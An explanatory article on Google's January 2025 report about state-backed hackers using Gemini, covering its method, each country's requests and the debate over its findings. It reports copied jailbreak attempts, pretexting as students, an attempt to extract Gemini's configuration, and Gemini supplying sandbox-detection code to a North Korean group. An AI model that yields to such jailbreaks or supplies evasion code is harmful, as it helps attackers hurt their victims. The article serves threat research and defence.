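# Google's January 2025 report on how state-backed hackers used Gemini

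## What Google examined and how

State-backed hackers and propagandists used Google's Gemini chatbot to do familiar work faster, mostly researching, fixing code, and writing and translating text. Google's investigators saw no sign that any of them had used it to develop novel capabilities.

Those are the main findings of *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a thirty-page study that Google published on 29 January 2025. Gemini is an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents and write code in reply to a typed request, or prompt. Only the company that runs such an assistant can see what its users type, so a study of this kind has to come from that company.

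### The investigators and their terms

The report comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers and influence campaigns. Google formed GTIG by combining Mandiant Intelligence, which it acquired with the security firm Mandiant in 2022, and its in-house Threat Analysis Group (TAG). In November 2019, TAG alone was tracking more than 270 targeted or government-backed groups from more than 50 countries, according to Google's *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation*. GTIG's files on many such groups therefore predate Gemini.

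Security analysts use the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for a well-resourced intruder who can stay inside a network for months. Google applies it to government-backed hacking in general, both espionage and attacks that destroy data or disable systems. An information operation (IO) is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence people online. Google's examples are sockpuppet accounts (fake personas run by a hidden operator) and comment brigading, in which many accounts flood a discussion together.

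To sort what the hackers asked for, GTIG used the attack lifecycle, a standard division of an intrusion into stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, credit the seven-stage version to the defence company Lockheed Martin. The stages run as follows:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
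2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the victim, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw in the victim's system to make it run.
5. Installation: the attacker plants software that will stay in place.
6. Command and control: the attacker steers that software from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as copying documents.

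Under this scheme, asking Gemini to add encryption to existing malicious code counts as weaponization, and asking for help silently deploying an Outlook plug-in to every computer on a network counts as installation. Google wrote in its summary that APT groups used Gemini in "several phases" of the lifecycle, but in a later caption it wrote "all phases", and the accompanying figure has entries at every stage.

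A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. When that training works, Gemini gives a safety response, either declining or offering only general, harmless advice. Google described one APT group that copied a jailbreak from the internet, pasted it into Gemini and added a coding task. Gemini supplied a short Python script that converted text from one encoding to another, then gave a safety response when the user asked for the same thing in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. The group tried a second public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding a website with traffic. Gemini refused, and the user left the session. GTIG saw only "a handful" of such attempts, which all used copied prompts and all failed. Other users reworded a refused request or sent it again.

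### The question and the reason for asking it

In the foreword, Google complained that much of the discussion of hackers and AI was "confined to theoretical research". Such studies can show that a misuse is possible, but not that anyone is doing it. Three months later, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, made the complaint more sharply in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writing that anecdotes about one-off incidents were distorting the picture and that much of the discourse could feel "overly alarmist" (Joyce, 2025).

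Google released the study together with recommendations for policymakers and an essay by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, according to Google's *AI and security* (2025). TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* quotes Walker, who took the finding to mean that defenders are "still ahead" for now and called for government policies that would help American companies keep their lead in AI.

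GTIG asked how these groups use AI in their operations and whether any of that use amounts to "novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published almost a year earlier, used nearly the same words to report that Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet observed "particularly novel or unique" techniques of this sort. Google described its results as consistent with those of its "industry peers".

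The two studies also have similar designs. Microsoft began with the infrastructure of groups it already tracked and passed what it found to OpenAI, which could look for the same groups among its users. Microsoft then profiled two Chinese groups and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. They asked for background research, basic scripts, phishing text and explanations of known software flaws, much like the requests GTIG would later see. Microsoft concluded that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". Google's study was much broader, covering APT groups from more than 20 countries as well as information operations, which Microsoft's five profiles do not include.

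### From a known group to its prompts

GTIG did not search all Gemini conversations for suspicious requests. It started from groups it already knew and worked towards their prompts.

The first step is to track hackers in the usual way. *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) explains how Mandiant's analysts do this. They start with small technical traces, such as internet addresses and domain names, and cluster those that appear to belong together. From a cluster they infer what sort of people the hackers are, how skilled they are and what they want. They name a group or the government behind it only after that, if the evidence allows. Attribution can take a long time. After the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which intruders reached many organisations through one company's software, Mandiant published details of the attackers under a provisional label,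 UNC2452. It merged that cluster with APT29, a group it already tracked, many months later.

The second step is to match those traces with activity on Google's own services. Google wrote that it uses "a wide variety of technical signals" to track groups and their infrastructure, and that it can correlate those signals with activity on its platforms. It did not list the signals, presumably because a list would show hackers what to hide. In a simple hypothetical case, someone signs in to Gemini from an address that GTIG has already tied to a phishing campaign.

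GTIG then examined the matched users' prompts to the Gemini web application, the public chat website. Analysts read some of the prompts and used an LLM to help with the analysis.

The order of these steps matters because it is often hard to tell a prompt's purpose from its text alone. One group asked for help with Impacket, a set of Python tools for working with network protocols that many people use for legitimate purposes. Google treated the request as malicious because of who was asking. Another group asked for cover letters and average salaries, as any job seeker might, and GTIG connected the prompts to a known North Korean scheme to place workers in foreign companies under false identities. However, GTIG judged most of the prompts from Russian APT groups to be benign, although it had identified the users as state-backed hackers. Each item in the data therefore depends on two judgements,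 one about who the user was and one about the purpose of the request.

GTIG also distinguished between asking a model for help and directing it to carry out part of an attack. For example, a hacker might have Gemini draft a phishing email but still send it themselves, or might instruct an AI agent to find private data and send it out. The "overwhelming majority" of what Google observed was hackers asking for help.

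Because GTIG started from known groups, the dataset contains only prompts from users whom GTIG had linked to groups it was already tracking. The dataset would leave out any group that GTIG had never noticed, and any known group whose members used accounts that nobody had connected to it.

### What Google did not publish

Google published counts of groups and shares of use, but not the total number of prompts it examined. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of all IO prompts, for example, which could mean hundreds of prompts or many thousands. One group, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of the use by Iranian APT groups. Google found APT groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users but described only those from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia.

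About two months later, Rodriguez and colleagues published the closest figure to a total. They analysed more than 12,000 real-world instances of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which GTIG had catalogued, and they listed the dataset behind the January 2025 report among their sources. Many of their examples match that report's almost word for word. Others concern criminals who used AI to write more persuasive fraudulent business emails, which suggests that the catalogue included more than Gemini prompts from state-backed groups. They also did not equate an instance with a single prompt, so 12,000 cannot be used as the missing total.

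Google referred to "the period of analysis" without saying when it began or ended. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place over the course of 2024, and Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an update published that November, mentions a "baseline observed in 2024". These sources establish the year but not which Gemini models answered the prompts, because Google replaced its models more than once in 2024.

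Google gave no error rate for the two judgements behind each item, who typed a prompt and what it was for. It also did not explain how the analysts and the LLM divided the work, or how often a person checked the LLM's interpretations. Collier and Ronis stress that attribution comes in degrees. A team may be highly confident that Russia sponsored an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. The January 2025 report rarely grades its confidence in this way. It uses the phrase "high confidence" in a forecast that North Korean hackers will stay interested in AI, but gives no confidence rating for its many statements that a particular group typed a particular prompt.

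The counts of groups also depend on judgement, because analysts have to decide where one group stops and the next begins. Mandiant and TAG had tracked groups separately and under different names, and GTIG began to roll out a common naming scheme, in which APT42 is now CALANQUE ION, only in July 2026. Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) warns that no two organisations see exactly the same threats and that their lists of groups can rarely be compared directly. Another company with the same evidence might have counted a different number of groups.

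The report includes almost nothing about what happened outside the chats. Google published no data on whether a script from Gemini ever ran on a victim's network, whether a phishing email that Gemini had polished fooled its recipient, or how much time the hackers saved. GTIG could link prompts to real targets in one case, where a North Korean group had asked about organisations that it had also tried to attack in campaigns that Google detected and disrupted. Google did not say whether Gemini's answers had played any part in those campaigns. Its one observation about the results of information operations was that videos with AI-generated news presenters, which a pro-China network known as DRAGONBRIDGE had been posting since 2022, had not drawn significantly more engagement from real viewers. However, the network had made the early videos with a commercial AI service, so the observation is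 not evidence of what Gemini contributed.

The detailed evidence covers only Gemini, and only its use through the chat page. The January 2025 data exclude the separate interface that lets software developers connect their own programs to Gemini. For the November update, Google drew on a wider base, which it called the "broader threat landscape". Other companies' tools appear in short notes. North Korean IT workers, for example, held accounts on two writing assistants, and the North Korean group APT43 had visited several public chatbots and image generators for purposes that Google called unclear. In these cases GTIG could see that someone had used a tool but, unlike with Gemini, had no record of the prompts.

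Google devoted less than a page to criminals who hack for money. It reported that throughout 2023 and 2024 sellers on underground forums advertised chatbots without safety limits, including FraudGPT and WormGPT. It also reported that fraudsters had used manipulated video and voice recordings to trick businesses into making payments. Google relied on press reports for WormGPT's use in fraudulent business emails.

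## What each country's groups asked Gemini to do

In the days after publication, news reports gave very different totals for the groups that had used Gemini. Google had published separate counts of APT and IO groups for each country it described, but no overall total.

### Counting the groups

| Country | APT groups | IO groups | Published shares of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | over 10 | 8 | Largest share of APT use; three quarters of all IO prompts |
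| China | over 20 | 3 | DRAGONBRIDGE: about three quarters of Chinese IO use |
| North Korea | 9 | none described | none |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | KRYMSKYBRIDGE: half of Russian IO use |
| Total | over 42 | 15 | |

The Hacker News added the two totals and reported "over 57 distinct threat actors". SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* used only the APT total and attributed the groups to Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and "at least 16 other countries", although Google's counts cover only the four named countries. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet*, gave no total and quoted only the Chinese and Iranian counts.

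Google also said that APT groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, a figure that is easy to confuse with the "over 20" Chinese groups. It did not say how many groups each of the unnamed countries had, but there were at least 17 such countries, each with at least one group. Together with the groups from the four named countries, Google must have seen more than 59. Volz and McMillan, writing in the Wall Street Journal, gave no exact total and referred to "dozens of hacking groups in more than 20 countries". All four named countries have generally denied American hacking allegations, according to the longer extract from their story in Slashdot's *Chinese and Iranian Hackers Are Using US AI Products To Bolster Cyberattacks*.

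The number of groups is a poor guide to how much each country used Gemini. Google counted roughly twice as many Chinese APT groups as Iranian ones, but the Iranian groups used Gemini more.

Across all countries, APT groups mainly used Gemini for help with code, research on publicly known software flaws, general technical research and translation, background on likely targets, and advice on what to do inside a network after breaking in. The mix of uses differed by country.

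### Iran

Iranian APT groups researched defence organisations, foreign governments and individual dissidents. Several asked about weapons and defences against them, including particular drone models, jamming satellite signals and F-35 fighter jets, and Israel's missile defences. They also had Gemini translate texts into Farsi, Hebrew and English. Their coding requests included correcting errors, collecting text from websites and logging details of a page's visitors. Some asked how to extract messages and contacts from Android phones.

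More than 30% of this use came from APT42. Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues (2024) judged in *Uncharmed*, a Mandiant study of the group, that it works for the intelligence organisation of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Its hackers pose as journalists or event organisers and write to their targets, sometimes for several weeks, before sending a link to a fake login page. They have imitated The Washington Post and other publications with web addresses that differ from the real ones by a letter or so. In March 2023 they sent a fake video-meeting invitation in the name of a supposed human rights activist.

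APT42 asked Gemini for help researching its targets and writing convincingly, which deceptions like these depend on. The group looked up individual policy and defence experts, generated text on cybersecurity themes, tailored material to a US defence organisation and asked for translations into fluent English.

Google was inconsistent about what APT42 mainly used Gemini for. In its summary, it wrote that the group focused on phishing, reconnaissance and cybersecurity-themed content. On its page about APT42, it wrote that most of the group's efforts went into researching publicly known software vulnerabilities. For example, APT42 requested a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and asked about flaws in particular companies' products. The Hacker News repeated the first description and SC Media the second. The second is more surprising, because Rozmann and colleagues describe a group that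 gets into networks mainly by deceiving people. Google published no breakdown of APT42's prompts that would show which description is correct.

APT42 also asked for help with a training course for a red team, a group of security staff who test their organisation's systems by attacking them. The course was to cover how red teams can use AI. Google took this as a sign that APT42 was studying AI for offensive purposes.

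### China

Google wrote that the Chinese groups used Gemini like "an IT admin seeking to streamline, troubleshoot, or automate their tasks". An intruder inside a company's network has many of the same jobs to do as the people who run it. Both may need to find out which computers and accounts exist, install a program on many machines at once or move large files.

An intruder can use the same skills for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others on the same network), privilege escalation (gaining more powerful rights than the intruder started with), exfiltration (copying data out of the network) and avoiding detection. Google thought that many of the Chinese groups' requests for scripts were meant for this stage of an attack, after the group had got in.

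Several requests concerned Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. The group that wanted to silently deploy an Outlook plug-in also asked how to remotely read Windows event logs, which record activity on a computer. It also wanted to identify the computers that administrators were using. Other groups asked about recording passwords on a server-management system or about a file-sharing tool that was mishandling Chinese characters.

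The Chinese groups also used Gemini to study targets. They researched the US military, American IT companies and publicly available information about US intelligence personnel. They tried to work out which internet addresses belonged to the US government, and looked for the domain names of targets, mostly government agencies, in eight countries. One group also asked how to use a database that stores connections between things, and another asked for an explanation of a malicious script.

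One group asked Gemini for help reverse-engineering Carbon Black, a security product that watches computers for signs of an intrusion, but Gemini did not provide it. The same group pasted in some compiled Python code and asked Gemini to turn it back into readable code. Google could not tell why the group wanted this.

APT41, another Chinese group, asked Gemini about the system it was running on, including its internet address and network configuration. Gemini replied with publicly known information and said the rest was confidential. Google counted this as a failed attempt to extract sensitive information, but did not say whether Gemini had access to the confidential details.

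### North Korea

The nine North Korean groups researched companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, along with the South Korean and US militaries and German defence organisations. They also asked about cryptocurrency, free web hosting and South Korea's nuclear power plants, including the plants' locations and security. Google says Gemini answered the questions about the plants with facts that were easy to find on the web.

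Gemini also wrote code for some of these groups. One asked for a program to record from a webcam. Gemini supplied several versions, but the group kept asking, and Google thought the answers might be frustrating it. Another group wanted code to detect a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Security analysts often open suspicious files in such a machine, known as a sandbox, so that the files can do no damage. Malware that detects the sandbox can stay inactive and appear harmless. Gemini supplied short pieces of code for simple virtual machine checks.

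The cover letters were for a different kind of operation, a scheme in which workers get jobs under false identities and send their wages to the North Korean regime. Google wrote that the scheme involved thousands of workers and had affected hundreds of U.S. companies. The group that asked for the letters also asked for work proposals and for information about jobs on LinkedIn and exchanges with overseas employees. A chatbot could help someone who has to apply for many jobs in a foreign language.

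Accounts of the scheme's purpose differ. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described it as a way to steal intellectual property, whereas Google's January report mentions only wages. Collier (2025), in the GTIG article *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale*, wrote that the workers earn revenue for the North Korean regime but also expose their employers to espionage, data theft and disruption. Collier also reported that the operations had been growing, particularly in Europe.

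Other evidence supports GTIG's reading of the job applications. GTIG had also found that the workers held accounts at Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to help train AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reported a similar use of ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned accounts that appeared to belong to several deceptive employment campaigns by IT workers.

### Russia

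Google saw only three Russian APT groups using Gemini, and most of their prompts were benign. The malicious requests Google described came from one group, which asked Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language, add encryption to some code and explain how a piece of public malware worked.

Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* suggested that the Russian groups' interest in encryption might reflect links between the Russian state and ransomware gangs, who encrypt victims' files and demand payment. Google did not make this connection. Encryption has many other uses in malware, and a North Korean group had also asked Gemini for help with encryption.

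Russia has some of the world's most capable state hackers, so the low numbers need an explanation. GTIG did not know the reason but offered three possibilities:

1. The hackers may have avoided Gemini because they did not want a Western company to monitor them.
2. They may have used models from Russian companies, or run models on their own computers.
3. They may have preferred other Western models.

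Some evidence supports the third explanation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that a Russian group called Forest Blizzard had used the company's services to research satellite communications and radar imaging, and to get help with scripts. So at least one Russian group had been willing to use an American chatbot. However, OpenAI announced in February 2024, early in the year that Google studied, that it had closed the accounts it had identified. The announcement may have made other Russian hackers more careful, which would support the first explanation.

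A fourth possible explanation, which the data cannot rule out, is that Russian hackers used Gemini more than GTIG could see because they kept their Gemini accounts well separated from their other operations.

### Information operations

Google's percentages for information operations (IO) groups from Iran, China and Russia are easy to misread because they are shares of different totals. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of all IO prompts, whereas the figures for DRAGONBRIDGE and KRYMSKYBRIDGE are shares of Chinese and Russian IO activity, respectively. Groups outside Iran accounted for only about a quarter of IO use, so DRAGONBRIDGE must have produced less than a fifth of the total and KRYMSKYBRIDGE less than an eighth.

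**Iran.** The eight Iranian groups used Gemini mostly to work on text. They often mix original articles with material borrowed from elsewhere, and they used Gemini to translate news-like articles and explain unfamiliar phrases. They asked for English that sounded like a native speaker's and asked Gemini to rewrite passages about immigration and crime in a particular style or tone. They also requested a report critical of Bahrain, criticism of a government minister and a French headline that would attract viewers. To reach more people, they asked for catchy video titles, hashtags and articles that would rank well in search engines.

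**China.** DRAGONBRIDGE, the most prolific information operations (IO) group that Google tracks, mainly asked Gemini questions about the features of different social media platforms and subjects of interest to the Chinese government. It asked for articles or other content in only a handful of cases. Chinese IO groups in general were interested in American and Taiwanese politicians' attitudes to China. Google classed one request, for a profile of a media company, as the creation of a false persona.

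DRAGONBRIDGE already had far more content than viewers. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, reported that Google had disabled more than 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels in 2023, 80% of which had no subscribers. Google also suspended more than 900,000 videos, 30% of which had never been viewed. Most of the engagement, including comments, came from the network's own accounts. A tool that produced more articles would not have solved this problem, although one that made them more persuasive might have helped. Butler also reported that a small part of the network's activity, mainly on X, attracted more apparently genuine engagement. It relied on subtler methods, including AI-generated images, posts copied from real users and accounts that posed as Americans.

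**Russia.** Google connects KRYMSKYBRIDGE to a Russian consulting firm that works with the Russian government. In a 2023 review of the war in Ukraine, Google listed it among commercial organisations that run covert campaigns for state clients, and said it targeted the Russian public. People associated with organisations once controlled by the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin accounted for about 40% of Gemini use by Russian information operations. Google also found that Doppelganger, a campaign known for imitating legitimate news outlets, had used Gemini.

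Most of the Russian requests were for general research on subjects from the war in Ukraine to the prices of online services. The groups also had Gemini translate text, rewrite headlines and suggest ideas for publicity campaigns. Several requests were about AI, such as how to build an online chatbot or which tools programmers use to work with language models. Google thought the Russians might be interested in developing AI on infrastructure they controlled. If so, that would fit GTIG's second explanation for why Russian hackers used Gemini so little, although these requests came from other groups.

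Russian campaigns also used AI tools other than Gemini. In 2024, a pro-Russia network called CopyCop published articles on fake news sites. Some of the articles still contained hidden data showing that someone had told a language model to rewrite real news with a political slant. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, June 2026) describes the growing use of AI for planning, research and content as a trend in pro-Russia operations.

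### What Gemini refused

According to Google, Gemini helped with common tasks such as summarising, explaining and simple coding, but gave safety responses to "more elaborate or explicitly malicious tasks". Some of the copied jailbreaks ended with an instruction to write malware or ransomware, and Gemini refused those too.

Other users wanted help attacking Google's own products. They asked about phishing Gmail users, stealing data from Gmail accounts, bypassing the checks on new Google accounts, and writing a Chrome infostealer, a program that collects private data such as saved passwords. Google's lists for individual countries contain seven such requests, six of them from North Korean groups. Google wrote that all the attempts to abuse its products failed.

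Google added that Gemini had not produced malware or other "content that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". This statement appears in a paragraph about attacks on Google products, but TechTarget quoted it as a statement about Gemini's responses in general. That broader reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, which says that Gemini gave a North Korean group code for detecting sandboxes and that APT42 used Gemini to prepare material for phishing campaigns.

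Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told TechTarget that hackers were readily using these models to write code that is not malicious in itself, such as the Chinese group's code for reading Windows event logs. In her view, they had many ways to speed up their work without asking for anything a model would refuse. An ordinary question would not trigger a safety response that depends on its wording.

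Google did not publish how many requests Gemini refused, or what proportion. By November 2025, Google was reporting that hackers had gone beyond copied jailbreaks and reworded requests by pretending to be students or researchers to get restricted information.

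## What "productivity gains" and "no novel capabilities" prove, and to whom

Google's central finding was that hackers got "productivity gains" from Gemini but were "not yet developing novel capabilities". Google never defined either phrase. Some readers concluded that people had exaggerated the danger of AI-assisted hacking, while others took the finding as a warning.

### What the phrases mean

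Judging by Google's examples, a productivity gain means doing a known task faster, more often or with less skill. Google still used the phrase this way in February 2026 to describe hackers who had sped up their reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). A novel capability means doing something that attackers could not do before. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) later gave an example of what it would count as novel: malware that uses AI to change its own behaviour while running.

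The meaning of "no novel capabilities" depends on whether "attackers" means one particular group or attackers in general. A gang that writes its first working ransomware can do something new, even if other gangs have been writing ransomware for years. Google seems to have meant attackers in general, because it wrote that AI helps less skilled hackers "incorporate existing techniques" and did not count this as a novel capability. The finding could therefore be true even if some groups did things in 2024 that they could not have done in 2023.

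Joyce restated the finding in November 2025, writing that hackers had been using Gemini "mostly for productivity gains" up to the January 2025 report. This claim is slightly looser because "mostly" allows exceptions.

Google compared skilled hackers' use of generative AI to their use of two ready-made attack tools, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a free collection of code for exploiting known software flaws. The user picks a flaw, a target and what should happen if the attack works. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that is mainly useful after a break-in. The user plants a small program on a computer to control it remotely. Security staff use both tools to test their own organisations, and hackers use them (often with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike) to avoid writing everything themselves.

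The comparison is less reassuring than it may sound. Neither tool depended on a new kind of attack, but both let people use existing attacks they could not have programmed, and defenders now put a lot of work into detecting the tools. The comparison is also inexact. Metasploit contains code written for particular flaws, whereas a chatbot will attempt a much wider range of tasks but may get them wrong. Google can also see what people do with Gemini and close their accounts, which nobody can do with a copy of Metasploit on a hacker's laptop.

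### Three examples near the line

**Translating a phishing text.** APT42 asked Gemini for translations into fluent English. A human translator could have done the same work, and APT42 already had people who could keep up a false identity for weeks, so the group probably gained little more than time. A group with no good English writers would gain more, because fluent translations would let it deceive people who might otherwise have been alerted by clumsy language. This ability would be new to the group, though not to hackers in general.

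A Russian group asked Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language. The new program was meant to do the same thing as the original, and a competent programmer could write it by hand. However, antivirus software often recognises malware by characteristic sequences in its code, and a rewritten version may no longer contain them. Google did not explain why the group wanted a new version.

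A single rewrite is a productivity gain, but a program that could keep altering itself faster than defenders can learn to recognise it would be more than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experimental malware along these lines, which contacts an AI service while running and requests code to evade antivirus software.

Less skilled hackers are the hardest case. Google wrote that AI lets them develop tools "more quickly", which assumes that they would have succeeded eventually, but some would have given up. Google did not identify any group that had made this kind of progress.

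Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use "throughput uplift" for attacks at greater speed and scale, and "capability uplift" for improvements in skill that let more people launch sophisticated attacks. If AI helped a beginner build a sophisticated tool they couldn't have built otherwise, they would call this a capability uplift. GTIG, however, treated help for less skilled hackers as a productivity gain. Two parts of Google could therefore agree on the facts of an event and still classify it differently.

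Later evidence has not settled how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI has made only a limited contribution to the overall rise in data and password theft, but that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it. The report also says it is unclear whether using AI to develop malware and other attack tools has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication.

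### When more of the same becomes something new

Speed can decide whether an attack works. Several of the groups in Google's data researched publicly known software flaws, which are useful only until the victim installs a fix. If a company takes two weeks to install one, a group that needs three weeks to turn a published description into a working attack will fail. If AI cuts those three weeks to one, the attack succeeds, although the group is doing the same work as before.

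Speed also helps hackers recover from setbacks. The security firm Bitdefender publicly analysed the malware of a hacking group called SilkParasite. Defenders can use such an analysis to find and remove the malware. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this would once have set the group back significantly, but that the group can now use AI to replace the malware and return relatively quickly.

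The effect of volume depends on cost. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that advanced AI is dangerous in hacking mainly because it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. High costs have tended to restrict complex attacks to well-resourced groups. To find out which stages are expensive, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen major past attacks, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds, without AI. On average, weaponization accounted for about 36% of the estimated cost, reconnaissance for about 19%, and installation for only about 3%.

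These averages give a rough idea of what a productivity gain might be worth. If AI halved the cost of weaponization and reconnaissance and changed nothing else, an attack would cost about 28% less, and a budget for eight attacks would cover eleven. Halving the cost of installation, the stage at which a Chinese group wanted help with its Outlook plug-in, would save less than 2%. The value of Gemini's help therefore depends on which tasks it sped up and by how much, but Google listed the tasks without measuring the savings.

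Phishing may be especially sensitive to cost because, as a Slashdot commenter pointed out, a broad campaign can miss most of its targets and still be worthwhile if each success costs no more than it would with older methods.

It still makes sense not to call every large productivity gain a new capability, because defenders can often handle a larger number of familiar attacks by doing more of what they already do, such as installing fixes sooner. A new technique may require a new defence. Google's distinction is therefore useful for deciding what kind of defence to build, but it is a poor guide to harm, because a familiar attack can still cause a hospital to lose its records.

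### Whether Gemini supplied anything useful

The finding of productivity gains is also hard to reconcile with Google's statement that Gemini had produced nothing that "could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". If that statement applied to all of Gemini's answers, it would undermine the finding, because useless answers cannot make hackers more productive.

The contradiction disappears if Google meant only attempts to abuse its own products, but then it made no claim about whether Gemini had helped hackers attack anyone else. Google may instead have meant that Gemini never supplied a complete piece of malware. This would be true of the answers Google described, but hackers can assemble malware from harmless-looking parts, such as the sandbox checks Gemini wrote for a North Korean group.

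### The argument that people overstate the threat

Google provided most of the material for this argument. It wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) told readers that, despite some headlines, the situation was "not quite as bad as it could be". SC Media wrote that the hackers' use of Gemini had "only" led to productivity gains, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had reported something similar the year before. A commenter on Slashdot joked that hackers were using new tools for the same things as everyone else. None of them set out a full argument, but together their points suggest the following one:

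1. GTIG was watching some of the best-resourced hackers in the world.
2. Those hackers used AI only for ordinary tasks.
3. Microsoft and OpenAI had seen the same thing in 2024.
4. Therefore, people overstate the threat from AI-assisted hacking.

GTIG could study only the hackers who chose to use Gemini, and careful ones may have avoided a Western company's product, as Google suggested of the Russians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hackers can instead use capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so work offline where no one can monitor them. If the most capable groups did this, Gemini's records would contain mainly their routine questions and the work of less careful groups. The mostly benign Russian prompts fit this explanation, but they would also fit a group with little interest in AI.

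Google's detailed evidence covers only Gemini, and other AI systems may have been better at hacking or had weaker safeguards. A refusal also doesn't show whether a language model could have done the task. Google wrote only that a Chinese group's attempt to reverse-engineer Carbon Black was unsuccessful. Gemini may have declined to help, or it may have tried and failed.

Direct tests are better evidence of ability. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges and allowed it up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often on challenges that involved avoiding detection (40%) and least often on those that involved exploiting software flaws (about 6%). It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations of the same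 idea. The researchers judged that the model could not give hackers breakthrough capabilities. The result supports the sceptics more strongly than Gemini's refusals do, but it applies only to that model and that test.

Microsoft and OpenAI reported similar findings, which makes it less likely that Google's result was due to some peculiarity of Gemini. However, they used much the same method, so they would have missed the same careful hackers. Microsoft also hedged its conclusion more than Google did, reporting only that it had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques. Both companies' findings cover an earlier period, when hackers had less experience with these tools.

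Google sells both AI and security services, so it has reasons to play down misuse of its AI and to emphasise the threat from hackers. A finding that hackers are getting faster but have not achieved anything new suits both businesses. This is a reason to want an outside check on the data, but it does not show that the finding is wrong. Google also published unflattering details, such as the code that Gemini wrote for North Korean hackers.

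Despite these objections, the sceptics can still cite the finding as good evidence against the claim that state-backed hackers were already using public chatbots to invent new kinds of attack. It is much weaker evidence about hackers who run their own models, and it doesn't show that faster versions of old attacks are harmless.

### The argument that the threat is serious

Other readers focused on how many groups were using Gemini and what they might do next. According to Voice of America's *Generative AI makes Chinese, Iranian hackers more efficient, report says*, hackers had been using Gemini to "supercharge" their attacks on American targets. Central Banking's *Google study shows cyber threat actors’ increased use of AI* raised the possibility of a threat to financial stability, with implications for central banks and regulators, although Google had not discussed the financial system.

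Volz and McMillan opened their Wall Street Journal story by saying that foreign hackers were using AI to "bolster" their attacks, but added that the groups seemed to treat Gemini "more as a research assistant than a strategic asset". Lazzaro reported that hackers had developed no new attacks, but she warned against complacency, arguing that cloud computing had greatly expanded the ways hackers could attack and that AI would probably change things even more.

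By the end of 2024, dozens of state-backed groups had tried Gemini, and between them they had used it for every stage of the attack lifecycle. Google used the words "not yet" twice in its summary, and it expected hackers to adopt new models and "agentic systems", which can carry out a series of steps with less human direction. The argument is that if so many groups were already practising with a chatbot, they would be ready to use something more powerful when it arrived.

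However, hackers can adopt a tool without doing harm with it. The North Korean group that kept asking for webcam code may never have got a version it liked. Google gave no number of victims and no success rate, so "supercharge" is a claim about effects that Google had not measured. The entries at every stage of the lifecycle have the same weakness, because they record only what hackers asked about, and a hacker may ask for help with a stage that was never much of an obstacle.

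Researchers have also read too much into the finding. Rodriguez and colleagues cite it as evidence for three kinds of risk: capability uplift, throughput uplift and new threats from autonomous systems. It is reasonable evidence that hackers were trying to work faster, and some evidence that AI can help the less skilled. It provides almost no evidence about autonomous systems, because nearly all the hackers in Google's data were asking for help with work they would do themselves.

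Similarly, the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites Google, alongside OpenAI and the AI company Anthropic, in a passage arguing that AI's performance in tests is "translating into real-world impacts". It attributes to the companies the claim that state-linked and criminal groups use AI to analyse published flaws, evade detection and write code for hacking tools. Google's January 2025 report supports the claim that such groups use AI, but it contains no measurements of impact.

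The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, warning that reports from security companies and AI developers rarely show with confidence that AI caused a trend. An increase in recorded attacks could come from AI, better detection or something else.

The words "not yet" are a forecast that the 2024 data could neither confirm nor refute. Google's stated reason was how quickly new models and agents were appearing. That was a good reason to keep watching, but Google did not say how soon it expected a change or what the first sign of one would be.

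### How Google used the finding in policy

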